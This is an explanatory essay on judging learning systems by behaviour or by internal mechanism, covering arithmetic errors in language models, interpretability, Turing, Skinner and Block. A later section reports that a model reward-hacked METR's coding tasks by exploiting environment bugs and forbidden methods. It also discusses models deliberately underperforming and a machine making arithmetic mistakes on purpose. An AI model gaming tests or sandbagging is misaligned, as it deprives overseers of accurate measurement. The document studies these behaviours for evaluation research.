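# Behaviourist and cognitive evaluation of learning systems, and whether neural networks can be judged only from outside

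## Three ways to judge a learner

Behavioural and cognitive evaluation are two approaches to finding out what a learner has learned. A learner here is any system, animal or machine, that changes through experience. In a behavioural evaluation, the examiner chooses inputs, records the responses and judges the learner by them, without making any claim about how it produces them. In a cognitive evaluation, the examiner judges the learner by a model of its mechanism, the internal process that turns an input into a response. Psychologists developed both approaches by studying animals and people, and argued over them for much of the twentieth century. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, have revived the argument because researchers can read every number inside a network but still mostly do not understand how it works.

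Suppose a network gets every sum on an addition test right. Examiners could judge whether it has learned arithmetic in three ways. One may be satisfied with the score. Another may set harder and stranger problems and use the mistakes to infer what procedure the network follows. A third may read the numbers inside the network and change a few to see what happens, which is hardly possible with a child. Examiners who use different methods can reach different conclusions about the same network.

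### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small, similar units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where f is the fixed function and b is another adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next.

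Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the first answers are nonsense. A training program compares each answer with the desired one, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times. A language model is trained this way on text. It receives a passage cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, groups of digits) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. If the model learns to add correctly, it does so because these adjustments produced weights that can perform addition, not because someone programmed in the rule for carrying a one.

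The weights stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers that the units compute for a given input, and they change with every input. For example, "36 + 59" and "21 + 17" run through the same weights but give different activations.

Engineers call a device a black box when they know its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. For neural networks, the term covers two situations. Outsiders cannot look inside many commercial models because the companies keep the weights secret. The companies' own engineers can read the weights but still cannot explain how the model works in terms that people can use, a problem called opacity. Taylor and Taylor (2020) describe both situations in *Artificial cognition*. To illustrate opacity, they point out that fifty years would not be long enough to read every parameter of some image-classifying networks.

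### Scoring the responses

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave a set of well-known language models the plainest possible examination. For every length from 1 to 100 digits they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, asked for each sum, and told the model to write just the answer. They marked generously: if a response contained several numbers, one correct number was enough. Accuracy fell well below 100% for nearly every model as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. (The models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.)

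Even a score of this kind rules out some explanations of how a model gets its answers. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a model that adds such numbers reliably cannot be looking the answers up in a memorised table. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which judges a machine by its conversation alone, is based on a similar assumption that a machine is unlikely to pass a demanding enough test through tricks.

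A score does not show how a learner got its answers. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run computer code, and it did far better than the others because it usually wrote a short Python script and copied out the result. Judged by score alone, it is the best adder of the group, but Python did the adding. A schoolteacher would take away a pupil's calculator and test again. A strict behaviourist could likewise turn off code execution without giving up any principle, since this only changes the conditions of the test. But the examiner needs some idea of how the learner gets its answers to know that there is a tool to remove.

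### Working back from the responses

When a pupil writes 52 − 37 = 25, a marker can simply mark it wrong, but a curious teacher will ask how the pupil got 25. The pupil may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top, so that 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or the pupil may have borrowed properly to get 12 − 7 = 5 and then forgotten to reduce the 5 tens to 4. Both procedures give 25, so the teacher needs another problem to distinguish them. On 54 − 37, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 23, and one who forgets to reduce the tens will write 27.

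In the 1970s researchers began writing software to do this kind of diagnosis. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a system that models a student's misconceptions to explain the student's mistakes as well as identify them. Brown and Van Lehn report that two such programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of precisely defined "bugs" in subtraction. This is cognitive evaluation because it produces a model of the student's procedure, though the only evidence was students' written work.

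Response times can also serve as evidence. Taylor and Taylor trace the method to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who used it in 1868 to separate stages of mental processing. The experimenter measures how long a person takes to react to a signal, then how long they take on a task that also requires telling two signals apart and choosing a response. Subtracting the first time from the second gives an estimate of how long the telling apart and the choosing take. Performance on problems unlike the practised ones, called transfer, gives a further clue, because different procedures fail on different problems.

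Language models' mistakes can be analysed in the same way. Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of error account for 87.9% of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number were shifted by a column, so it answers 555555 + 123456 as if it were 5555550 + 123456. In a close carry error, it carries a one from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10, so that 45 + 35 becomes 70. Close carry errors seem to occur independently of one another. If a model errs on each borderline column with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 82% for a 2% error rate and ten borderline columns. GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software splits long numbers into groups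 of three digits from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a shorter group, which may cause the misalignment.

Researchers can also run experiments to test a guess about a model's procedure without looking inside the model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy should fall as the numbers being added get longer, assuming the model handles all lengths in the same way. A Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model fit the formula, but Gemini Pro did not. The researchers suggested that Gemini Pro switches between algorithms at different lengths. To test this, they wrote a prompt that forces one digit-by-digit procedure and avoids the word "addition". All three models then fit the formula. This supports the guess about switching, though making a model write out every step may also steady its performance in other ways.

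Some error patterns are harder to explain. *Close enough?* (2026) examines multiplication by two small models of the Qwen3.5 family and reports that wrong digits in the tens column were 12.7 times more likely to differ from the correct digit by an even number than by an odd one. Missing a carry of one would make the digit wrong by one, an odd number, so simple carrying slips cannot be the main cause. Something in these models seems to produce a digit that is correctly even or odd but the wrong size, and the errors alone are not enough to identify it.

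### Opening the network

Internal inspection means reading or altering a network's weights and activations to find out how it works. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it to study short arithmetic problems in four openly available models, chiefly Llama3-8B. To find the components that help produce the answer, they first ran the model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced a single component's activation with the saved one, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift indicates that the component helps produce the answer. By their measure, the components found this way account for 96% of the model's performance on such problems.

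Within those parts, about 200 neurons (single units) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. One of these neurons becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether a number is even. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules like these. Switching off the neurons behind one rule reduced accuracy more on problems where the rule applies than on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that each favour some answers and together usually favour the right one, rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. The work covers only numbers small enough to fit in a single token, and the researchers acknowledge that they looked for kinds of rule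 that a human would recognise.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computes the approximate size of the answer while a parallel path computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated a description of the school method of carrying the one, so an examiner who relied on that description would have been wrong about the mechanism.

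Inspection can also change how an examiner reads the errors. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers by the model Qwen3-4B. It proposes that close carry errors come from rounding a noisy estimate, whereas an examiner might have taken them as a sign that the model adds column by column and sometimes forgets a carry. The estimate is of the "carry potential", the total value that flows into a column from everything to its right. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. On this hypothesis, the model rounds its estimate down, so a little noise can make it carry when it should not if the true value is 0.95, or miss a carry if the true value is 1.05.

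Those are the same slips that Bie and colleagues counted, and they would look the same on paper whether the cause was a forgotten carry or a noisy estimate, a problem known as underdetermination. Wen and colleagues also looked beyond the answers by training probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. The probes could often recover the correct digit where the model had written a wrong one.

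Inspecting a network's internals also has limits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found carry information with probes but did not show that the model uses it, and questions whether the addition circuits discovered so far are the only ones. A finding about one network may also not hold for another. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on suitably formatted multiplication problems builds an explicit internal record of the carry. According to the paper, large language models differ because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

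### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists of the last century could not directly inspect the processes inside a person's mind. Behaviourists scored responses, while cognitive psychologists used responses to infer the process that produced them, so both camps observed mostly behaviour. Taylor and Taylor stress that cognitive psychologists built robust models of perception, attention and memory without ever observing those processes directly.

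Behaviourism began as a revolt against introspection, in which trained observers reported on the contents of their own minds. Its manifesto was a lecture that John B. Watson gave at Columbia University in 1913. *Commentary on "Psychology as the Behaviorist View It"* (Wozniak, 1997) recounts that the lecture became famous among later psychologists who had grown up with psychology as the "science of behavior". In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) complained that introspection gave no way to settle disagreements. If a psychologist could not reproduce a result, colleagues blamed the psychologist's untrained introspection, whereas physicists in the same position would blame the apparatus. Watson wanted a science whose goal was "the prediction and control of behavior", and which could predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. He had studied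 wild birds by watching them, rearing their young and using nests and eggs to steer their behaviour, and he proposed to study people in a similar way.

Methodological behaviourism, usually credited to Watson, limits scientific evidence to what different observers can check, though it allows that inner events may well exist. B. F. Skinner's radical behaviourism holds that thoughts and feelings are real and are themselves behaviour that only one person can observe, though people often mistake it for a denial that anyone has thoughts. Skinner denied that thoughts and feelings explain the rest of behaviour. If somebody drinks "because he is thirsty", the hours without water explain both the thirst and the drinking. By the same reasoning, "she carries the one because she understands place value" only puts off the real explanation, which is the pupil's history of practice and correction.

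The difference between the two doctrines matters a good deal for neural networks. Watson complained that nobody could check an introspective report, but that complaint does not apply to activations, since anyone who has the weights can compute the same ones. Skinner's objection still applies, because he could accept every measurement that Nikankin and colleagues made and still say that the explanation of the model's sums lies in its training.

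In 1957 Skinner extended his theory to language in *Verbal Behavior*, which the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked in a 1959 review. Chomsky argued that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" had exact meanings in experiments with rats but lost them when Skinner applied them to conversation. He also argued that explaining how people constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met before requires an account of their internal rules. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, restate his objection as the claim that behaviourism cannot distinguish a system that has learned the rules from one that has memorised the correct responses. That claim is too strong, because a test with enough new problems does expose pure memorising, as the twenty-digit sums show. It is harder for a behaviourist to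 distinguish two systems that use different rules but give the same answers on every problem in the test.

Skinner never answered the review in detail. Over the following decades, most psychologists came to explain behaviour by internal representations and processes, a change that historians call the cognitive revolution. The digital computer helped, because people already explained its behaviour by the program inside it. The revolution was less abrupt than its name suggests, since Edward Tolman, a behaviourist, had argued much earlier that his rats formed maps of their mazes.

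### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information, and he too used addition as an example. The first, at the computational level, is what the system computes. A child with a pencil and a shop's cash register both compute the sum of two numbers. The second, at the algorithmic level, is what procedure and notation the system uses. The child works in decimal digits from right to left and carries, while a machine may do the same in binary. The third, at the implementation level, is what physically carries out the procedure, such as nerve cells or transistors. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and each can run on many kinds of physical material.

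A test score is evidence about the computational level, and strictly only for problems like those in the test. Error patterns, response times and the swapping of activations are all evidence about the algorithmic level, though the first two are observed from outside the system and the third from inside. The weights are harder to classify. A complete list of them is closer to a wiring diagram of the cash register than to the procedure the child learned. The list looks like an algorithm because a patient person could follow it, multiplication by multiplication, and arrive at 95, but it contains no reference to digits, columns or carries. A system is opaque when we have its wiring diagram but not its procedure.

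Whether Llama3-8B has learned arithmetic then depends partly on which level we are asking about. It computes the right function for most small numbers but, according to Nikankin and colleagues, uses a procedure that isn't taught in schools. People who accept both claims could still disagree about whether it has learned to add.

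## The case for judging a learner by its responses

People who disagree about whether Llama3-8B has learned to add could agree on a test and accept the result. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed this for a much bigger question, whether machines can think. He wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced it with a question that an experiment could decide.

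### Turing's examination

The experiment is a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator can still ask about poetry, chess or arithmetic. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

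Turing pointed out that teachers already use oral examinations to catch pupils who have learnt something "parrot fashion". He imagined a candidate whose sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The candidate says that "a winter's day" would scan but that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine that only plays back a recorded sonnet would fail at the first question. The method works because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer, which the setter of a written paper cannot do.

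Turing was answering Professor Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, we could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. We get by with a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to demand more of machines. One could object that we extend the convention to other people partly because they are built as we are, which is not true of a computer. Turing's argument has force only for someone who thinks that we credit other people with thought mainly because of their conversation.

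Turing claimed less than people sometimes attribute to him. He allowed that consciousness is mysterious, and that a machine might do something worth calling thinking but fail his test because it thinks so differently from a person. Failing is therefore only weak evidence that a machine doesn't think, though passing is evidence that it does.

Turing also foresaw that examiners might have only a machine's responses to judge it by. He wanted the imitation game to be open to machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict what it would do. The engineers of language models are in roughly the same position.

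Elsewhere in the paper, Turing gave an example that is awkward for anyone who relies on responses alone. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anybody to learn enough from its replies to predict any reply to an untried number. Because the program followed fixed rules, someone who could read it could work out the next reply, but an outsider could collect replies for years and be no better at guessing it.

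### Skinner's objection to inner explanations

Turing's examiner does not need to know how a learner works inside. Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, went further and argued that explaining behaviour by what happens inside holds research back. He used "theory" more narrowly than scientists usually do, to mean an explanation of behaviour by events at some other level, described in different terms. Explanations that appeal to changed connections in the nervous system are theories in this sense, as are those that appeal to expectations and pleasures, or to hidden states that psychologists postulate without claiming to observe them.

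Skinner objected that appealing to such events puts off the real explanation, as with the man who drinks "because he is thirsty", though he did not deny that they may occur or that other sciences may study them. Here he stressed the effect on investigators. If "it expects food" seems to explain why an animal acts as it does, they are likely to stop looking for conditions they could vary and measure, such as how often food has followed the action before. He added that most theories are eventually discarded, along with most of the research done to test them.

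Skinner wanted a good measurement in their place. He defined learning as a change in the probability of a response, and he took the rate of responding as evidence for that probability because it rises smoothly as a single animal learns and falls when the rewards stop. One theory of the time held that effortful responses build up an internal "reaction inhibition" that suppresses later ones. Skinner described an experiment in which a pigeon hung in a jacket with its head free while the experimenter moved it nearer to or further from the key it pecked. If hard pecking built up inhibition, the bird should have stayed slow for some time after returning to an easy distance, but its rate changed at once.

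This is good evidence against reaction inhibition, but a weak argument for doing without theories. The result was worth having because the theory implied something definite about the pigeon. A cognitive psychologist could accept the experiment and conclude that psychologists need better theories.

An experiment with another of Skinner's pigeons shows what a careful behaviourist can find out without a theory of what happens inside the animal. The bird faced three keys. The middle one lit up red or green, and pecking it lit the side keys, one red and one green. When every correct response brought food, the pigeon learned to peck the side key that matched the middle one. When food came only now and then, it switched to what Skinner called a spurious solution. It pecked the middle key and then the red side key if the middle key was red, but waited if the middle key was green. It collected all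 the food available, and its count of matching responses was high.

Skinner could see the shortcut in the record because the responses came in steps that followed the red light. He then changed the task so that food came only for choosing the opposite colour, where a preference for one colour does not work. When he changed it back, the pigeon matched both colours. He did not need to ask what the bird understood, but he did need to look at more than the total and to know which change in the task would make the shortcut fail.

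### What a held-out test guarantees

Engineers judge neural networks in much the same spirit, although their reasons come from statistics. In a held-out test, they set aside some examples before training, train the network on the rest, and score it on the examples it has not seen. A large network can memorise its training examples, so a perfect score on those shows little. Turing preferred an oral examination to a recitation for the same reason. A score on held-out examples, however, comes with a mathematical guarantee that engineers can use without knowing how the network works.

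Let p be the network's true accuracy, meaning the share of all the questions from some source that it would get right. The examiner cannot ask them all, so she draws n at random and finds that the network gets a share p̂ of them right. Since the network is fixed, each random question is like the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability p. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the measured share can be out by t or more:

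P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the examiner sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 questions, t is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 0.043. If the network gets 870 of the 1,000 right, she can report that its true accuracy lies between 82.7% and 91.3%, using a method that produces an interval missing the true accuracy at most one time in twenty.

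The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible questions. A thousand random sums are enough for the nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, whether the network carries digits or uses a set of heuristics. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400. For the 100 sums that Bie and colleagues set at each length, the margin is 13.6 points.

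The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The examiner draws the questions independently, and from the same source as the cases she cares about. A thousand questions written from fifty templates carry less information than a thousand separate ones, and a network in use often meets cases unlike those in its test.
- The questions had no influence on the network. This fails if they leaked into the training text, or if engineers kept adjusting the network until its test score improved. Even with no adjusting, an examiner who tests 100 finished networks on the same 1,000 questions and reports the best needs a margin of 6.4 points instead of 4.3.
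- The network stays the same from one question to the next, and its answers do not depend on the questions that came before.
- The marks are right, so that "correct" on the answer sheet means what the examiner wants it to mean.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. A network with 99% accuracy could fail on every sum of a rare kind, such as those in which a carry runs through ten columns, if that kind makes up less than 1% of the source. This hardly matters to somebody choosing between two translation programs, but it matters a great deal to somebody who will use the network mostly on the rare kind.

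None of these assumptions is about how the learner works, which is why the method suited machine learning so well. An engineer can try a design that nobody understands and use the held-out test to judge fairly whether it beats the old one.

### From scores to beliefs

A percentage does not settle whether a learner knows or believes anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), also relies on prediction. One could try to predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but a human opponent instead assumes that the program is trying to win and knows the position on the board, and works out what it ought to play. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that any system whose behaviour we can predict in this way, reliably and over a wide range, has beliefs, and that there is no further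 test for it to pass. Treating a lectern as something that wants to stay where it is, by contrast, gives us no new predictions.

Dennett kept words such as "belief", which Skinner wanted to remove from the science of behaviour. He expected that any system we can predict by attributing beliefs to it would have complicated internal workings, which cognitive science could study. But he denied that we must wait for the results before we speak of beliefs. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a huge table, is meant to show that a system could behave perfectly and still lack the beliefs we attribute to it.

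Dennett's criterion depends heavily on the words "over a wide range". In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers of science Friedman and Duede (2026) build on a similar idea, though they leave open whether language models have beliefs at all. Their target is research that looks for beliefs inside these models. Researchers usually count an internal state as a belief if it is mostly accurate, fits with other states of its kind, appears across many topics and influences what the model writes. They then train a probe on the model's activations for sentences labelled true or false and test whether it can sort new sentences.

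A state could pass the whole checklist and not be a belief, because it might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. To accept a statement is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A caterer may buy food for all eighty invited guests while believing that a few won't come. She uses the figure to decide what to buy and keeps her other plans consistent with it, much as she would if she believed it.

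Beliefs and acceptances differ in what changes them. A belief stays the same from one situation to another and responds to evidence, whereas an acceptance depends on what is at stake. Suppose that an examiner tells a language model when a supplier will deliver, and then asks it to plan a picnic around the delivery and also to plan a hospital's supply of a drug. The evidence is the same in both cases. If the model relies on the date for the picnic but orders a reserve for the hospital, it may merely have accepted the date. If it relies on the date in both plans and drops it only on hearing that the supplier is often late, that looks more like belief. (Though a sensible person who believed the date would also order a reserve of the drug, so the examiner would need many such cases, with the risks carefully graded.)

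Friedman and Duede think that existing probes are too coarse to make this distinction, but they do not show that no probe could make it. They admit that designing the right data for one would be a research task. A probe read in both the picnic and hospital cases might well track the difference. But the researcher would have to devise those cases first, which is much of what Friedman and Duede are asking for. Probes also have faults that better data would not fix.

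### The lesson from neuroscience

The argument has a model in biology. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists who hoped to understand the brain mainly by recording and manipulating its circuits. As Friedman and Duede recount it, Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would arrive at the idea of flight. A researcher has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute to flight.

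Its example of the weakly electric fish is more telling, because the researchers worked carefully and still missed something. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of them meet, each alters its field to avoid jamming the other. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. Then they watched the fish hunt and learned that signals across the whole body mostly occur during communication with other fish, while prey produces a signal over a small area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had never triggered.

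The same could happen to someone inspecting a language model. Swapping activations between two short sums shows which parts of the model matter for short sums, but may miss what the model does with long ones. The example supports studying behaviour first, but not studying behaviour alone, since the research ended by finding a mechanism, and Krakauer and colleagues wanted both kinds of work.

Friedman and Duede propose that a language model's equivalent of a habitat is the conversation. An examiner can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools the model can use, and how much earlier conversation it still has available. Its responses include both its text and the actions it takes with its tools. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views, for example on a ban on single-use plastics, and then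 had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model late in a long conversation can use that result without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

They also ask for severe tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a hypothesis about a learner is severe if the learner would almost certainly fail it when the hypothesis is false. The twenty-digit sums are a severe test of whether a model adds by a general method or looks the answers up. Even a memorised table of a trillion sums would cover only about one pair in 10²⁸, so the chance that it contains any of 1,000 random questions is about one in 10²⁵. The sums cannot show which of two sound general methods a model uses, because both would give the right answers.

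This approach supports only limited conclusions because, as Friedman and Duede say, behaviour in one setting need not hold in another. They regard the resulting slow progress as a merit, given what is at stake when companies deploy these models widely. But it is a problem for an engineer who must decide today about an untested setting.

### One set of runs and three scores

In June 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved hard to judge by the behavioural method. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

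METR gets a single figure from such results by fitting a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance can be written as 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the task's length and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the time horizon.

The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to do better without solving the task as set. The time horizon then depends on what the examiner does with those runs:

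| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same runs. Eleven hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used other test scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its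 rivals.

More tasks of the same kind would not have settled the matter. They would have reduced the sampling error that Hoeffding's bound limits, but no one disputed what happened in any run. The examiners had to decide which runs should count, and that depended on how the model got its answers. The final answers alone could not show this, just as the number of matching pecks could not show Skinner that his pigeon was ignoring the green light.

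A behaviourist can reasonably reply that METR discovered the cheating without looking at a single weight. It judged the model by what it did, and its definition of cheating refers to actions, not motives or representations. The model's response was the whole run, including every recorded step of the hours it spent writing and running code, and not just the last line. Evidence from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of recorded runs in which reviewers labelled this kind of behaviour, supports the reply. When METR had other language models search the runs for cheating, access to the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, seemed to make little difference. METR suspects this is because an attempt to cheat has to appear in the output, for instance in the code.

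METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that reviewers sometimes need to know the task well and read the code closely to tell a clever solution from an illegitimate one. Some cases stay doubtful even then. In one task, models often searched for an answer key that did not exist. METR counted this as cheating, but acknowledged that it is not clear whether searching for something that isn't there should count. In another, models used operations that the instructions ruled out, and METR could not tell whether they had adopted a strategy or had just lost track of the instructions. In both cases the actions are on record, but the reviewers lack agreement about how to classify them, and in the second the classification seems to depend on why the model did it.

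The reply is weaker when a model deliberately does worse than it can. METR found that the chain of thought was important for detecting this, probably because much of the underperformance doesn't show in the output. Nearly all of METR's examples came from models instructed to underperform, so they may be a poor guide to what a model would do unprompted. A behaviourist may fairly say that the chain of thought is text and so just another response, but an examiner who uses it as evidence of why the model failed is making a claim about the process behind the answer.

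Turing's paper contains an example of the same difficulty. One of his specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply is 105621. The correct answer is 105721, so the reply omits a carry into the hundreds column. Turing does not comment on the error, but he writes later that a machine playing his game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. An interrogator who caught the error could set more sums, or change the conditions so that mistakes no longer helped the machine. If it still made deliberate mistakes, she could not tell it from a machine that drops carries by accident.

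## The case for modelling what happens inside

The case for cognitive evaluation starts from the fact that different mechanisms can give the same responses and still deserve different verdicts. For example, one machine might drop carries on purpose when adding, and another by accident. A teacher would want to treat them differently, because the first can add and the second perhaps cannot. An examiner who judges by responses alone lacks the information about mechanism needed to tell such cases apart.

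*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a list of measured falls and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements, and on an imaginary assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time. The two scientists agree about every fact, but Dr Benchmark thinks understanding consists in performing well, while Dr Decode thinks good performance is only evidence of it.

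A behaviourist could come to agree with Dr Decode by asking one more question. If the list has no entry for 1.5 seconds, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION gives 11.0 metres. Chen and colleagues accept that someone who defines understanding purely by ability can prefer EQUATION for this reason. To challenge the behaviourist, the argument needs a learner that answers every possible question correctly and still deserves a poor verdict.

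### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), designed such a machine on paper. He was attacking a definition on which intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types. The machine works as follows:

1. The test lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed and English has a limited number of words, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite.
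2. A team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which the second speaker is always sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record the conversations on tape.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
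4. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine always has a sensible reply, so it satisfies the definition, but it only matches strings of letters. Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for any joke it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compared it to a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own skill. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

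Psychologism does not require intelligent systems to work as people do. Block imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but have a very different psychology, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument required only that one kind of internal mechanism disqualify a system from being intelligent. A person could therefore accept his conclusion and still regard a neural network as intelligent.

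The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) disputes the comparison with a toaster in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Another program could automatically convert it into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone composing them, much as engineers speed up software by working out results in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them, because the table is an optimised form of the same program. A defender of psychologism could answer that the thinking took place during the conversion and the table merely plays it back. The dispute is then about where the replies came from, which the interrogator cannot tell from the replies themselves.

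McDermott also points out that the table would have to store a delay for every character the machine types, since Aunt Bertha would presumably take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The interrogators must also not compare their conversations, since they might notice that one table produced them all.

### How much a limit on size restores

Nobody could build this table, because it would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰). Block cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. He also described a smaller version with one fixed reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's fifty sentences can then vary, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

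Block replied that the table only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition, and a definition of intelligence has to correctly classify any machine we can coherently describe. This is a fair answer to someone who offers a definition, but Turing may not have offered one. McDermott quotes the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing only needed his claim to be true in the actual world, where no machine could store or search such a table.

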